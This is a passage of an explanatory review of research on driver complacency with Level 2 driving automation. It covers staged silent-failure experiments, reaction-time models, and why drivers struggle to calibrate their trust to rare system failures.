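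The laboratory evidence therefore supports the claim that, under some conditions, people miss a larger share of failures as a machine becomes more reliable. The evidence is much weaker that this share rises enough to make the person and machine together perform worse. The near-perfect experiment also suggests a limit to the effect. If drivers already missed 66% of silent failures, an update that removed more than about a third of the failures would reduce the number missed, even if drivers missed all the rest.

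### More reliable or more automated

A manufacturer can improve a driver-assistance system by raising its reliability, so that it fails less often at the same job, or by raising its *degree of automation*, so that it does more of the job. Researchers divide the degree of automation into stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A collision warning belongs to the earlier stages, and automatic braking belongs to the last.

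Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on the degree of automation in a 2014 meta-analysis. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. A higher degree of automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (0.51), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to take over by hand (−0.34), and with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29). The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

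Every Level 2 system is past that point, because it steers and controls speed. The meta-analysis gives a reason to expect that someone supervising FSD will handle failures worse than someone driving with a collision warning. It does not show what happens when the same system's failure rate halves. It also measured how people coped after the automation broke down completely and they had to do the whole task themselves, whereas a car that misses a stop sign may drive on normally afterwards.

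Jamieson and Skraaning, in a response to the automation researcher David Kaber, accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their 18 studies reasonably. But they doubt that anyone can use such data to predict how people will perform with a complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. If city traffic is a complex system, a correlation from a desktop simulation may show the direction of an effect on the road but is a poor guide to its size.

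*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports a simulated air traffic control experiment in which participants had both a lower-degree aid, which highlighted aircraft that might conflict, and higher-degree automation. They were worse at noticing that the higher-degree automation had failed when the highlighting failed too. They seem to have relied on the highlighting to decide where to look. Having both could therefore be useful when only the higher-degree automation fails, but harmful when both fail.

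Many cars have a comparable aid, a screen that shows the vehicles and pedestrians the system has detected. The screen may help the driver notice when the car's planning software makes a mistake about a lorry that the system has detected. But a lorry that the cameras miss will also be missing from the screen, and a driver who checks the screen may then feel safer than one who only watches the road.

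### How often should a person look?

All of this research depends on the idea of complacency, which some psychologists think is faulty. Neville Moray argued that missing a failure does not prove that a person was watching too little. Someone with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and will miss some events even if they divide it in the best possible way. To call someone complacent, a researcher needs to know how often that person should have looked.

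In the gauge task, an uncorrected fault lasted ten seconds. If one look is always enough to spot a fault, someone who looks every ten seconds catches them all, and someone who looks every 20 seconds catches half. Over ten minutes, the first person looks 60 times and the second 30. With the better routine, which leaves two faults uncorrected, the 30 extra looks catch one more fault. With the worse routine, which leaves seven, they catch three or four more. Each look also takes attention away from the joystick and the fuel. A sensible person might well look less often at the better routine, and so miss a larger share of the faults it leaves, without being complacent.

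Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected in 2004 that "complacency" only seems to explain why operators miss failures. Investigators say an operator missed a failure because of complacency, and their evidence of complacency is that the operator missed the failure. Merritt and colleagues also find it somewhat circular to define complacency this way. They describe an alternative, close to what Moray asked for, that compares how often a person checks the automation with an optimal rate, but someone has to work out that rate.

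Eye-tracking lets researchers study how people monitor automation without relying on missed failures. According to Gouraud and colleagues, several teams, including Bagheri and Jamieson, found that people look at the underlying information less often when automation handles a task than when they do it by hand. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the relevant part of the screen than those who caught them. In the experiment with near-perfect automation, people who caught the failures looked longer at the central feed and returned to it more often.

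This answers the objection that the argument is circular, because how often people look and what they miss are now measured separately. It only partly answers Moray's objection, since people who look less may still be looking as often as they should. Looking is also not always enough. Two teams tried to prevent complacency by moving the automated display to the middle of the screen, and neither succeeded.

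*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains complacency mainly in terms of attention. They argue that complacency comes from the person, the situation and the automation together, and that people under pressure tend to favour the tasks they are doing by hand. They allow that this may be rational when the automation is very reliable. Merritt and colleagues add that complacency affects experts as well as novices.

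A person's own tendency toward complacency is harder to measure. Merritt and colleagues gave 475 people an online questionnaire about their attitudes to monitoring machines, then asked how often they would check the automation in various imagined situations, without having them watch a real machine. Monitoring scores correlated at −0.42 with complacency in those situations, so attitudes accounted for about 18% of the variation in what people said they would do.

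The standard is clearer for driving. A Level 2 driver has to watch the road continuously. In the stop-sign example, the driver has only 1.7 seconds to respond, so looking at the road every ten seconds would not be enough.

### What the gauges leave out

In these experiments, "reliability" usually means the share of events the machine handles correctly, not the number of failures per mile. A car that stops at 999 of 1,000 stop signs is 99.9% reliable in this sense, but its failures per mile also depend on how many stop signs it encounters per mile.

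The most reliable laboratory machines still fail far more often than a modern car. With the better gauge routine, participants had a failure to detect every five minutes on average, and the near-perfect system failed every 20 minutes. A car that fails once in 1,000 miles, driven at an average of 30 miles per hour, fails about every 33 hours, which is 100 times less often than the near-perfect system. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, and those watching the gauges knew the routine would sometimes fail. Drivers who have gone months without a failure have less reason to expect one, so they may well watch less closely than the participants.

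The four sessions also totaled only two hours, which is long enough to detect a vigilance decrement but not to learn how habits develop over a year of commuting.

The absence of danger, by contrast, probably makes volunteers less attentive than drivers. A driver has a strong reason to keep looking because missing a lorry may mean death, while a volunteer loses nothing by missing a drifting pointer. A road is also more interesting to watch than four gauges, and junctions or lines of brake lights give the driver some warning of where trouble is likely. The pointers move at unpredictable times without such warning, but the volunteer has ten seconds to respond and only one key to choose for each gauge.

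## Driving experiments with staged failures

In a driving experiment, researchers can let people get used to a car that works, make it fail at a chosen moment, and record where each driver was looking and what they did. Such an experiment comes closer than the gauge tasks to measuring the miss rate of a Level 2 driver, because the driver supervises only the car and has to catch a blocked lane or a steering error instead of a drifting pointer.

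### Five drives and a barrier

Nkusi and colleagues ran one of the few experiments to follow the same people through repeated drives with a Level 2 system in a city. Forty-five people in Munich drove a 25-minute commuting route five times in a simulator, a day or two apart. The experimenters asked them to imagine going home after a busy day and to make themselves comfortable. A tablet with a quiz and videos was within reach. Before every drive, the experimenters reminded them that they had to monitor the system and the road.

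The simulated car handled traffic lights, pedestrians and road signs, and drivers could take their hands off the wheel. Cameras tracked their eyes. Following current rules and test protocols, the car warned anyone who looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds within half a minute.

For 22 of the participants, the car handled everything until the last drive. For the other 23, it reached five announced limits on every drive, such as a left turn at a two-lane junction or heavy rain, and asked them to take over.

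About 19 minutes into the fifth drive, after about two hours at the wheel in total, both groups experienced the same silent failure. A construction barrier blocked the lane, and a sign 50 metres before it set a limit of 10 kilometres per hour. The car responded to neither, and its display still showed the automation as active. A driver who passed the sign at 30 kilometres per hour was 5.8 seconds from the barrier. With the hard braking assumed in the stop-sign example, that driver could wait about 5.2 seconds before braking and still stop in time, three times as long as in that example. Nkusi and colleagues consider the failure controllable for anyone paying attention.

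| Response to the barrier | No limits before (22 people) | Announced limits before (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Had not stepped in by the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had encountered no limits reacted significantly more slowly than those who had. If one driver is picked at random from each group, there is about a 67% chance that the one who had encountered no limits reacted later (95% confidence interval 51% to 84%).

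Nkusi and colleagues report near-collisions as a share of the drivers who had not stepped in by the sign, which was 42% in the group without limits and 27% in the group with limits. This excludes drivers who acted earlier, who were more common in the group with limits. Among all participants, the shares are 36% and 17%. A driver who came within exactly 1.5 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour had 12.5 metres left, more than twice the distance needed for a hard stop, so some of these cases were less alarming than the word "critical" suggests.

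Nkusi and colleagues expect better systems to reach fewer limits that trigger a warning, and think this will make the rare failures without warning more likely to turn dangerous. If they are right, eliminating handovers also removes reminders that the car needs a driver.

### Other explanations for the difference

The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random. The groups came from separate studies, one in spring 2024 and the other that autumn. In the group that met limits, 35% drove every day, compared with 14% in the other group, which alone might have made them quicker to react to a barrier. More people in the group without limits had taken part in simulator studies before (64% against 35%), which could have affected how seriously they took the drive.

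The group that met limits also trusted the car less from the start. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations before the first drive, when nobody had met a limit, and 0.86 before the fifth. Over the five drives, that group's trust score averaged 3.21, against 3.54 in the other group. Nkusi and colleagues argue that the limits kept trust in check, but most of the difference may have existed before anyone met one. In both groups, trust before a drive rose over the first few sessions, fell slightly in the days between sessions, and fell after the barrier. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how trust changed.

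The samples were also small. If both groups had been equally likely to come within 1.5 seconds of a collision, a gap of eight to four or larger would still occur by chance about one time in five. Two collisions against one are no evidence of a difference. The participants were mostly young men, with average ages of 26 and 28, so the results may not hold for older drivers.

The eye-tracking results are hard to interpret. Both groups spent about 20% of the time looking away from the road, and that share hardly changed between drives, probably because the car warned drivers who looked away too much. Among drivers who met no system limits, individual glances away seemed to get longer over the first four drives, but the researchers did not test this statistically.

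Drivers who had encountered the system's limits looked at the instrument display more, which Nkusi and colleagues interpret as better monitoring. They may equally have been watching for the takeover message, which appeared there. During the silent failure, the display showed no sign of trouble. These drivers still reacted faster, which suggests that watching the display did little harm or that practice in taking over made up for it.

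The experiment's biggest limitation is that the silent failure rate was the same for both groups, since neither had experienced a silent failure before the barrier. It therefore tests whether regular handovers keep a driver ready, not whether people supervise a car that misses a stop sign every week better than one that misses a stop sign every ten years. A manufacturer could act on the result without making the car less capable, by programming it to hand over whenever its confidence is low, as Nkusi and colleagues recommend.

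### Watching the obstacle and waiting

Drivers did worse in a real car on a Swedish test track. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) re-analysed experiments first reported in 2018 by Victor and colleagues. Seventy-six people supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 kilometres per hour. The "automation" was really a safety driver in the back seat, and it worked faultlessly. Participants had received written instructions or classroom training on the system's limits, with examples such as objects in the lane. If they looked away for too long or too often, a test leader triggered a reminder on the display.

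After half an hour, the car in front swerved aside and revealed either a stationary inflatable car or a garbage bag about 60 metres ahead. Participants could have glimpsed the object earlier, from a crest about 11 seconds away, before the car in front hid it again. The Volvo did not brake or warn them. At 70 kilometres per hour, a driver who waited for the object to reappear had about 1.7 seconds to start braking hard, the same as at the stop sign. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object.

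Only one of the 76 drivers looked away from the road in the last two seconds. Yet among those who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

Trust in the car seems to have delayed drivers' steering. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how far they had trusted the car to handle the object. The 46 with high trust and the 26 with low trust first showed surprise at about the same time, roughly seven and a half seconds before reaching it. But the high-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. All 21 who crashed had reported high trust. In an earlier analysis of the same experiments, Gustavsson and colleagues found that 95% of those who crashed had expected the car to act, although they had been told otherwise in the instructions.

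In the stop-sign example, these drivers would have completed the second step, seeing the situation, but not the third, understanding that the car would not respond. A camera pointed at their eyes would not have detected a problem in the final seconds.

Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay by what drivers expect to see. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows in the driver's view. Someone driving by hand brakes or steers when the image grows faster than expected, but someone who expects the car to brake tolerates more growth before acting. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues that fits this explanation. It tested adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. When the system failed without warning behind a braking car, its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control,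 who had no reason to expect the car to brake for them.

Looking at the road still matters. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, another analysis found that about 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the previous half-hour. Perhaps trust in the system led them to look away earlier and then to wait before intervening.

Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that participants rated their trust after they had hit or avoided the object, which weakens the evidence on trust. The outcome may have influenced the ratings, since someone who had just driven into a garbage bag had a reason to say they trusted the car. The division into high and low trust therefore depends on participants' memory, although the steering times do not.

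Everyone supervised the same faultless car, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done better in one that had already made mistakes. Since 28% of them crashed, extra complacency could have raised the crash share at most 3.6-fold, to 100%.

### Slower than driving by hand

Neither set of results includes people driving by hand, who might also have hit the barrier or the garbage bag. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of driving in a simulator in Leeds. Each of 48 drivers completed four urban drives of about nine minutes, two by hand and two with a hands-off Level 2 system, in daylight and after dark. About once a minute they met a pedestrian or an oncoming car, which moved into their path in half of these events and stopped in time in the rest.

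Drivers looked at the real hazards equally early in both modes, but with the automation on, they acted later.

| Hazard | Extra delay with automation |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.97 seconds |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.64 seconds |
| Oncoming car turning across | 1.05 seconds |

At 30 miles per hour, the car covers between 9 and 14 metres in that time. People driving by hand often slowed before the hazard had fully developed. With the automation on, drivers were also less likely to respond to pedestrians who never stepped into the road.

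The drivers waited to slow down even though Lee and colleagues had told them that the system could not detect hazards at all, so overtrust is not an obvious explanation. Part of the delay may come from having no hands on the wheel and no foot on a pedal, which makes slowing down a deliberate decision to interrupt the automation. The instructions to keep the system on as much as possible may have added to the delay, because a driver following them would tend to avoid braking for a pedestrian who might stop.

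This system handled none of the hazards, so high reliability cannot have caused the delay. Some of the miss rate therefore seems to come from having automation at all. An update that halves the failure rate would not necessarily increase that part of the miss rate.

The evidence is mixed on whether keeping hands on the wheel helps. On the Swedish track, 30% of drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 26% of those who did not have to, and the first group steered no earlier. However, Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers with their hands on the wheel reacted faster to silent failures. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the kind of failure may matter, because a driver holding the wheel might resist a sudden wrong turn by reflex but has no such reflex for an obstacle that the car is steadily approaching.

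### How long a driver takes

Most published reaction times come from experiments in which drivers get a warning. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on handovers from automated cars, mainly at Level 3. It defines takeover time as the interval from the car's request to take over to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

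An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average response time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Records from four manufacturers' cars give an average of 1.14 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. The distributions usually have a long tail of slow responses, so a car that allowed only the average time would give many drivers too little.

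These figures do not apply to silent failures, where there is no request to start counting from. Adding some time for noticing the problem would not fix this, because a driver who is watching the road may see the hazard before any warning would have sounded, and one who is not watching may never see it. The drivers on the Swedish track visibly reacted to the object more than seven seconds before reaching it, but most steered only in the last two seconds.

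Takeover time also ends with the first deliberate movement, which a driver can make before understanding the situation. An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is therefore compatible with Krikorian's statement that people need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured drivers' response times from the moment of failure. In their simulator, an automated car drove round a bend in trials lasting 15 seconds. At a preset moment, it began to steer slightly too much or too little and drift towards the edge, as a real car might if it followed the wrong road marking. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. In some trials they also had to listen for certain letters and count them, which took mental effort but left their eyes free to watch the road.

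Mole and colleagues measured the severity of a failure by the time *F* before the car would leave the road if nobody acted. If the driver takes over after a reaction time *R*, the time left is

T = F − R

The same reaction time can be safe in a slow drift and disastrous in a fast one, so they modelled T instead of R. In their model, T follows a normal distribution whose average is

μ = β₀ + β₁F + β₂L + β₃FL

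Here *L* is 1 if the driver is counting letters and 0 if not, and the experimenters estimated the four β values from the data. The last term lets the effect of mental load differ between mild and severe failures. The spread of T increases with F. The model also separates variation between drivers from variation in one driver's responses from one occasion to the next, so it can predict a range of responses for a driver who was not in the experiment.

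Drivers took longer to respond to milder failures, and their responses varied more. Mental load also affected when they responded and how they corrected the steering. Mole and colleagues use the fitted model to predict high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures on real roads.

The variation in drivers' reaction times matters as much as the average. Suppose a car will leave the road 2.5 seconds after a failure, and drivers react after 1.5 seconds on average. If reaction times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, about one response in 2,300 comes too late. If the standard deviation is 0.8 seconds, about one in ten does. An experiment that reported only the average would not show this difference. In practice, even more responses would be too late, because drivers also need time to steer back before the car reaches the edge.

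The model has no term for how often the car fails. Every trial contained a steering error, though some were negligible, so the participants were always waiting for one, as were those watching the gauges.

### Making failures easier to catch

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether a car can help its driver notice a failure that the car has not detected. Each of 48 drivers faced six of these silent failures in a simulated city. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle, and in another, the car drove towards roadworks. Although every driver had practised on one silent failure beforehand, drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed (about 15%).

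Drivers were less likely to take over at night or when something initially hid the hazard. They also had about 1.1 seconds less to spare with initially hidden hazards than with visible ones, and about 0.6 seconds less at night than by day.

The true miss rate was probably above 15%. Wang and colleagues paused the simulator as soon as a driver turned the wheel by ten degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way, and counted that as a success without testing whether the driver would have avoided the collision. Takeovers came on average only about a second before impact, so some would presumably have been too late.

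The drivers had one of four displays projected onto their view of the road: boxes around everything the car had detected, the car's planned path, both, or neither. In a failure, the box around a hazard could be missing, or the planned path could run straight through the hazard.

Drivers who saw only the boxes reported better awareness of the situation than drivers with no display, even though a missing box could have suggested that nothing was there. Those who saw the planned path, with or without boxes, trusted the car more. None of the three displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, but a further statistical analysis linked all three to more takeovers through better awareness. Only six drivers used each combination of display and lighting, and the practice failure had taught them what a missing box could mean. An owner who had never seen a failure might not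 notice that a box was missing.

Another approach is to keep the driver steering. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 drivers wearing virtual-reality headsets overtook slower traffic on a rural road. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one mode, the driver and the car both applied force to the wheel continuously, so the driver could correct the car at any time. In the other, the car steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over, which is closer to how people think of Level 2.

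When drivers shared the steering, they reacted faster, by 1.33 standard deviations, and kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist. The difference in reaction time may be partly due to how it was measured, because George and colleagues used a different signal in each mode to decide when the driver had responded. They present the results as preliminary evidence for their method of evaluation, not as general findings about drivers.

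If shared steering does work on real roads, it would lower the miss rate without changing the failure rate. But drivers would have to make the effort of steering for the whole trip, which many people buy these systems to avoid.

### Drivers who expect something to happen

Like the people watching the gauges, drivers in these experiments knew that researchers were studying them and may have guessed that something would go wrong. In Munich, among participants who had not encountered any system limits, glances away from the road seemed to get longer over four drives, then shorter in the fifth, before the barrier appeared. Nkusi and colleagues suggest that these participants expected something unusual in the final session. If so, the same barrier might have caught more of them off guard in the fourth drive.

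In the other simulator experiments, participants had even more reason to be ready. Lee and colleagues presented an event every minute, Wang and colleagues gave everyone a rehearsal, and George and colleagues warned drivers that the automation might cause a collision. Because these participants were prepared for trouble, their delays and misses are hard to attribute to an unfair surprise.

Other features of an experiment may make drivers react more slowly than they would on the road. As in the gauge experiments, nobody was in real danger. On the Swedish track, participants had a test leader and a safety driver behind them, and may have assumed that the researchers would not let them hit anything. Some may have thought a garbage bag was not worth swerving for, although drivers hit the inflatable car about as often (27% against 28%). The share of drivers who crash in an experiment could therefore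 be higher or lower than it would be in the same situation on a real road.

Staged failures are better suited to comparing conditions and finding which part of a driver's response went wrong. Because the researchers know when the failure began, they can distinguish a driver who never looked from one who looked but waited to act.

None of these experiments varied how often the car failed silently and then compared how drivers handled the same new failure. To do that, researchers would have to assign people at random to cars that fail often, seldom or never, and stage an identical failure at the end. They can surprise each person only once, so they would need many people. Suppose drivers missed 5% of failures in the less reliable car and 10% in the more reliable one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, the researchers would need about 435 drivers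 in each group, almost ten times as many as Nkusi and colleagues had in their two groups combined.

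## Whether drivers' trust can match the system's reliability

All 21 drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track said afterwards that they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle. Drivers might step in sooner if they knew more exactly what a car could and could not do. They would have to learn this from their own driving or from what someone tells them.

### What trust has to match

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the most widely used account of trust in machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust makes people more likely to rely on the agent, but it does not determine whether they do. Drivers who distrust the car may still look away when the phone rings. Others may trust it but watch the road closely out of habit, so a high score on a trust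 questionnaire does not prove poor supervision.

Too much trust and too little can both cause problems. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

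Besides calibration, they judge trust by its resolution and specificity. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A driver who trusts a car that fails every 1,000 miles about as much as one that fails every 100,000 has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver whose trust is highly specific might trust the car to stay in its lane but not to turn across traffic, and would trust it less when low sun shines into the cameras or after a software update.

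### One average for many roads

A driver can have the right average figure for a car and still misjudge it on every road. Suppose a car fails once in a million miles on motorways and once in 11,000 miles on town streets. Its owner drives 12,000 miles a year, 90% of them on motorways. The expected number of failures in a year is

10,800 / 1,000,000 + 1,200 / 11,000 ≈ 0.12

which is one failure in 100,000 miles. An owner who believes that figure is right about the year as a whole. On the motorway, however, the car is ten times more reliable than the owner thinks, and in town it is nine times less reliable. If the owner changes jobs and starts doing half the driving in town, the car will fail about once in 22,000 miles, with exactly the same software.

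The mismatch is even greater if the failures cluster in one kind of situation. Suppose all the failures in town happen on left turns across oncoming traffic, and the owner makes one such turn every ten miles. The car then fails on one in 1,100 of these turns and nowhere else in town.

A Level 2 driver has to watch the road everywhere, however reliable the system is. Knowing the system's weaknesses still helps, because a driver who knows that the car is weak at left turns can move a foot to the brake before each one. But accurate trust does not guarantee watchfulness. In the effort model, even a well-informed driver watches less as failures become rarer.

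In *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can tell which situations an automated car will handle reliably. Three engineers developing an automated Renault Twizy rated how reliably the finished car would handle nine situations in town. Then 62 students and university employees, none of whom had used an automated vehicle, rode through the same situations in a simulator. The simulator paused just before the car responded to each situation, and the participants rated how sure they were that the car would handle it.

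Participants trusted the car significantly less than the engineers did in three situations, including a pedestrian crossing and a roadblock, and significantly more in two, a junction and a hill. The engineers had worried about traffic rules at the junction and about oncoming cars appearing from a blind corner on the hill. There was no significant difference in the other four situations. A general question about trust in the car would have missed this pattern, because the errors went in both directions.

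The engineers' ratings are only three people's opinions of an unfinished car, so its true reliability could differ from both sets of answers. Participants' general trust in automated vehicles rose from 4.13 to 4.36 on a seven-point scale during the session, although they never saw the car deal with any of the nine situations, so an uneventful ride seems to have been enough to raise it.

### What one driver can learn

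Experience plays a vital role in calibrating trust, according to *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review by Walker, Forster and colleagues. But a driver whose car rarely fails learns very little about its failures from their own experience.

If failures occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is exp(−λn). For a car that fails on average once in 100,000 miles, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year has an exp(−0.12), or 89%, chance of seeing no failures that year. The other 11% of owners see at least one failure in 12,000 miles, which is more than eight times the true rate, so no owner's record for the year is close to the true rate.

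If the car failed once in 10,000 miles instead, 30% of owners would still have no failures that year. After a year without a failure, an owner who first thought the two rates equally likely should be only about 75% sure of having the more reliable car.

Statisticians have a shortcut for deciding what a clean record can rule out. They look for the rate at which a run of *n* miles without a failure would have only a 5% chance:

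exp(−λn) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives λn = 2.996, which is close enough to 3 that

λ ≈ 3 / n

By the *rule of three*, after *n* miles without a failure, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 3/n. A year of 12,000 miles without a failure therefore rules out only rates above one failure in 4,000 miles. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000 miles, an owner needs 300,000 miles without a failure, which takes 25 years at that rate of driving.

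Even then, the car has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. A car that averages one failure per 100,000 miles has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 miles without a failure, compared with 74% for a car that averages one per million miles. One failure along the way raises the requirement to about 474,000 miles, or nearly 40 years of driving.

Drivers need even longer to learn how reliable the system is in a particular situation. The owner in the earlier example makes 120 left turns across traffic a year. A year without a failure rules out only failure rates above one turn in 40, while the true rate is one in 1,100. The owner would need more than 27 years of turns without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than that.

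These calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same, but software updates change it. If the manufacturer releases a new version every two months, the owner drives 2,000 miles on each, and driving that far without a failure rules out only rates above one failure in about 670 miles. Owners can carry over what they learned from earlier versions if they assume that each is at least as good as the last. That is reasonable for average performance, but an update that improves how the system handles roundabouts could make it worse at left turns.

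The calculations also assume that drivers notice every failure. As the experiment with near-perfect automation showed, people who miss a failure can come to trust the machine more. But drivers also see many small faults, such as hesitation or needless braking, and may learn something from them. How much they learn depends on whether a car that hesitates often is also more likely to run a stop sign, and the two may be largely unrelated.

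Owners could learn how reliable the system is more quickly by pooling their experience, as long as they all used the same software and reported every failure. Twenty-five of them drive 300,000 miles in a year. But they hear about one another's cars through forums, videos and news stories, which are more likely to feature a spectacular mistake or a flawless trip across a city than an ordinary drive to work. Lee and See count reputation and gossip among the influences on trust, and when failures are rare, these may affect a driver's trust more than anything the driver has seen.

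### Trust after something goes wrong

In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) measured trust repeatedly during two simulator experiments to find out how long seeing a failure affects a driver's trust. A simulated Level 3 system drove on a motorway while participants played a game on a tablet.

In the first experiment, 31 people rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each of seven automated overtaking manoeuvres. Among those whose car did not malfunction, trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72, or by 0.69 standard deviations. An early request to take over briefly lowered it. The other participants' car malfunctioned halfway through. It sounded a signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road, and their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06. After one more successful manoeuvre, their trust was back at 5.74. By the seventh manoeuvre, it had reached 5.99, slightly but not significantly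 higher than in the group without a malfunction.

The quick recovery in trust may have been justified, because the car announced its own problem and dealt with it safely. A car that drove towards a barrier without warning would have given participants less reason to trust it. In the Munich experiment by Nkusi and colleagues, trust fell after the silent failure, but the study ended before it could measure whether trust recovered.

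A second request to take over, near the end of the drive, had a longer effect. Trust kept falling afterwards in both groups, although only one more measurement followed.

The second experiment, with 47 people, tested the effect of prior information. Kraus and colleagues told some participants that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and let them practise with a malfunction. The warning did not significantly reduce their trust at the start (5.19, compared with 5.33 without it). When the malfunction happened during the main drive, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among people who had not been warned, but only from 5.75 to 5.67 among those who had.

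Kraus and colleagues conclude that prior information prevents the decline, but the two groups that saw the malfunction had only 11 and 12 people. The researchers tested for a dip within each group and did not report a direct test of the difference between the groups. It is also unclear what the result means for safety, because informed drivers may have expected the fault and so learned nothing new from it, or they may have come to regard faults as normal and harmless.

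Only a measure of behaviour could distinguish these. Kraus and colleagues measured trust and beliefs about the car, not how closely people watched the road or how well they took over. Their experiments therefore show that trust scores changed, but not that supervision improved. The researchers recommend adding behavioural measures in future studies.

### From trust to attention

People who trust a self-driving car more seem to watch the road less. In *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers’ behaviour*, Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022) gave a trust questionnaire to 90 people and selected the 20 most trusting and the 20 least trusting. All 40 rode in a simulated Level 4 car on a motorway at 130 kilometres per hour. The trusting drivers spent less time looking at the road and more time on other activities, such as games on a tablet. Trust rose in both groups during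 the drive, though Manchon and colleagues report that critical situations may reduce it temporarily.

The participants were free to look away and could not have taken over. The experiment therefore shows what trusting people do when nobody asks them to supervise, which may differ from what they do when supervising is their job. Selecting participants from the two extremes of trust also makes the link between trust and attention look stronger than it would in an ordinary group of drivers. The groups also differed in gender, with 14 men among the 20 trusting drivers and 14 women among the 20 distrustful ones.

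An experiment that changes people's trust avoids the last problem. Manchon and colleagues cite one by Körber and colleagues, in which participants took longer glances at another task after favourable information about the automation than after unfavourable information. There, higher trust came with less attention to the road, so a manufacturer that reassures its customers may also lead them to watch the road less.

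But attention is only part of supervision. In another experiment, the same team (Manchon, Bueno and Navarro, 2023) found that people's initial trust did not affect how well they took over. Lee and See describe a more surprising result from a gauge-watching experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency to complacency caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for others to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

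A driver's general willingness to trust machines therefore poorly predicts whether they will miss a failure. Their expectations of a particular car in a particular situation, as on the Swedish track, may predict this better.

### Showing drivers how sure the car is

If drivers can't learn a car's weak points from experience, the car could display them as they arise. In a simulator experiment by Helldin and colleagues, which Walker, Steinke and colleagues describe, drivers saw seven bars showing how able the car was to keep driving itself. Compared with drivers without the bars, they trusted the car less and looked at the road less, but took over faster when they had to. In a later experiment by Kunze and colleagues, drivers with continuous feedback also trusted the car less, but in poor visibility they paid more attention to the road and did less of their other tasks.

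In a 2013 study by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, a simulated car showed some drivers a symbol when its automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers had a longer time to collision than drivers without the symbol. They also rated the car as more trustworthy.

| Experiment | Trust with the display | Supervision with the display |
|---|---|---|
| Helldin and colleagues | Lower | Less time looking at the road, faster takeover |
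| Kunze and colleagues | Lower | More attention to the road in poor visibility |
| Beller and colleagues | Higher | More time left before a collision |

All three experiments found some improvement in supervision, but trust fell in two and rose in the other. A change in trust therefore doesn't show whether a display makes people safer. A useful warning may lead drivers to trust the car less in fog but more overall, because they know when to worry. When drivers take over faster despite looking less, as they did with the seven bars, they are probably using the display to decide when to look.

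That strategy works only as long as the display is right. Helldin and Kunze tested snow and fog, conditions in which a car can detect that its sensors are impaired. If a car misses a stop sign without detecting a problem, all seven bars may stay lit, and a driver who has learned to look up only when the bars drop won't be watching the road. Wang and colleagues did test silent failures, and found that showing the planned path raised trust but had no significant direct effect on takeovers.

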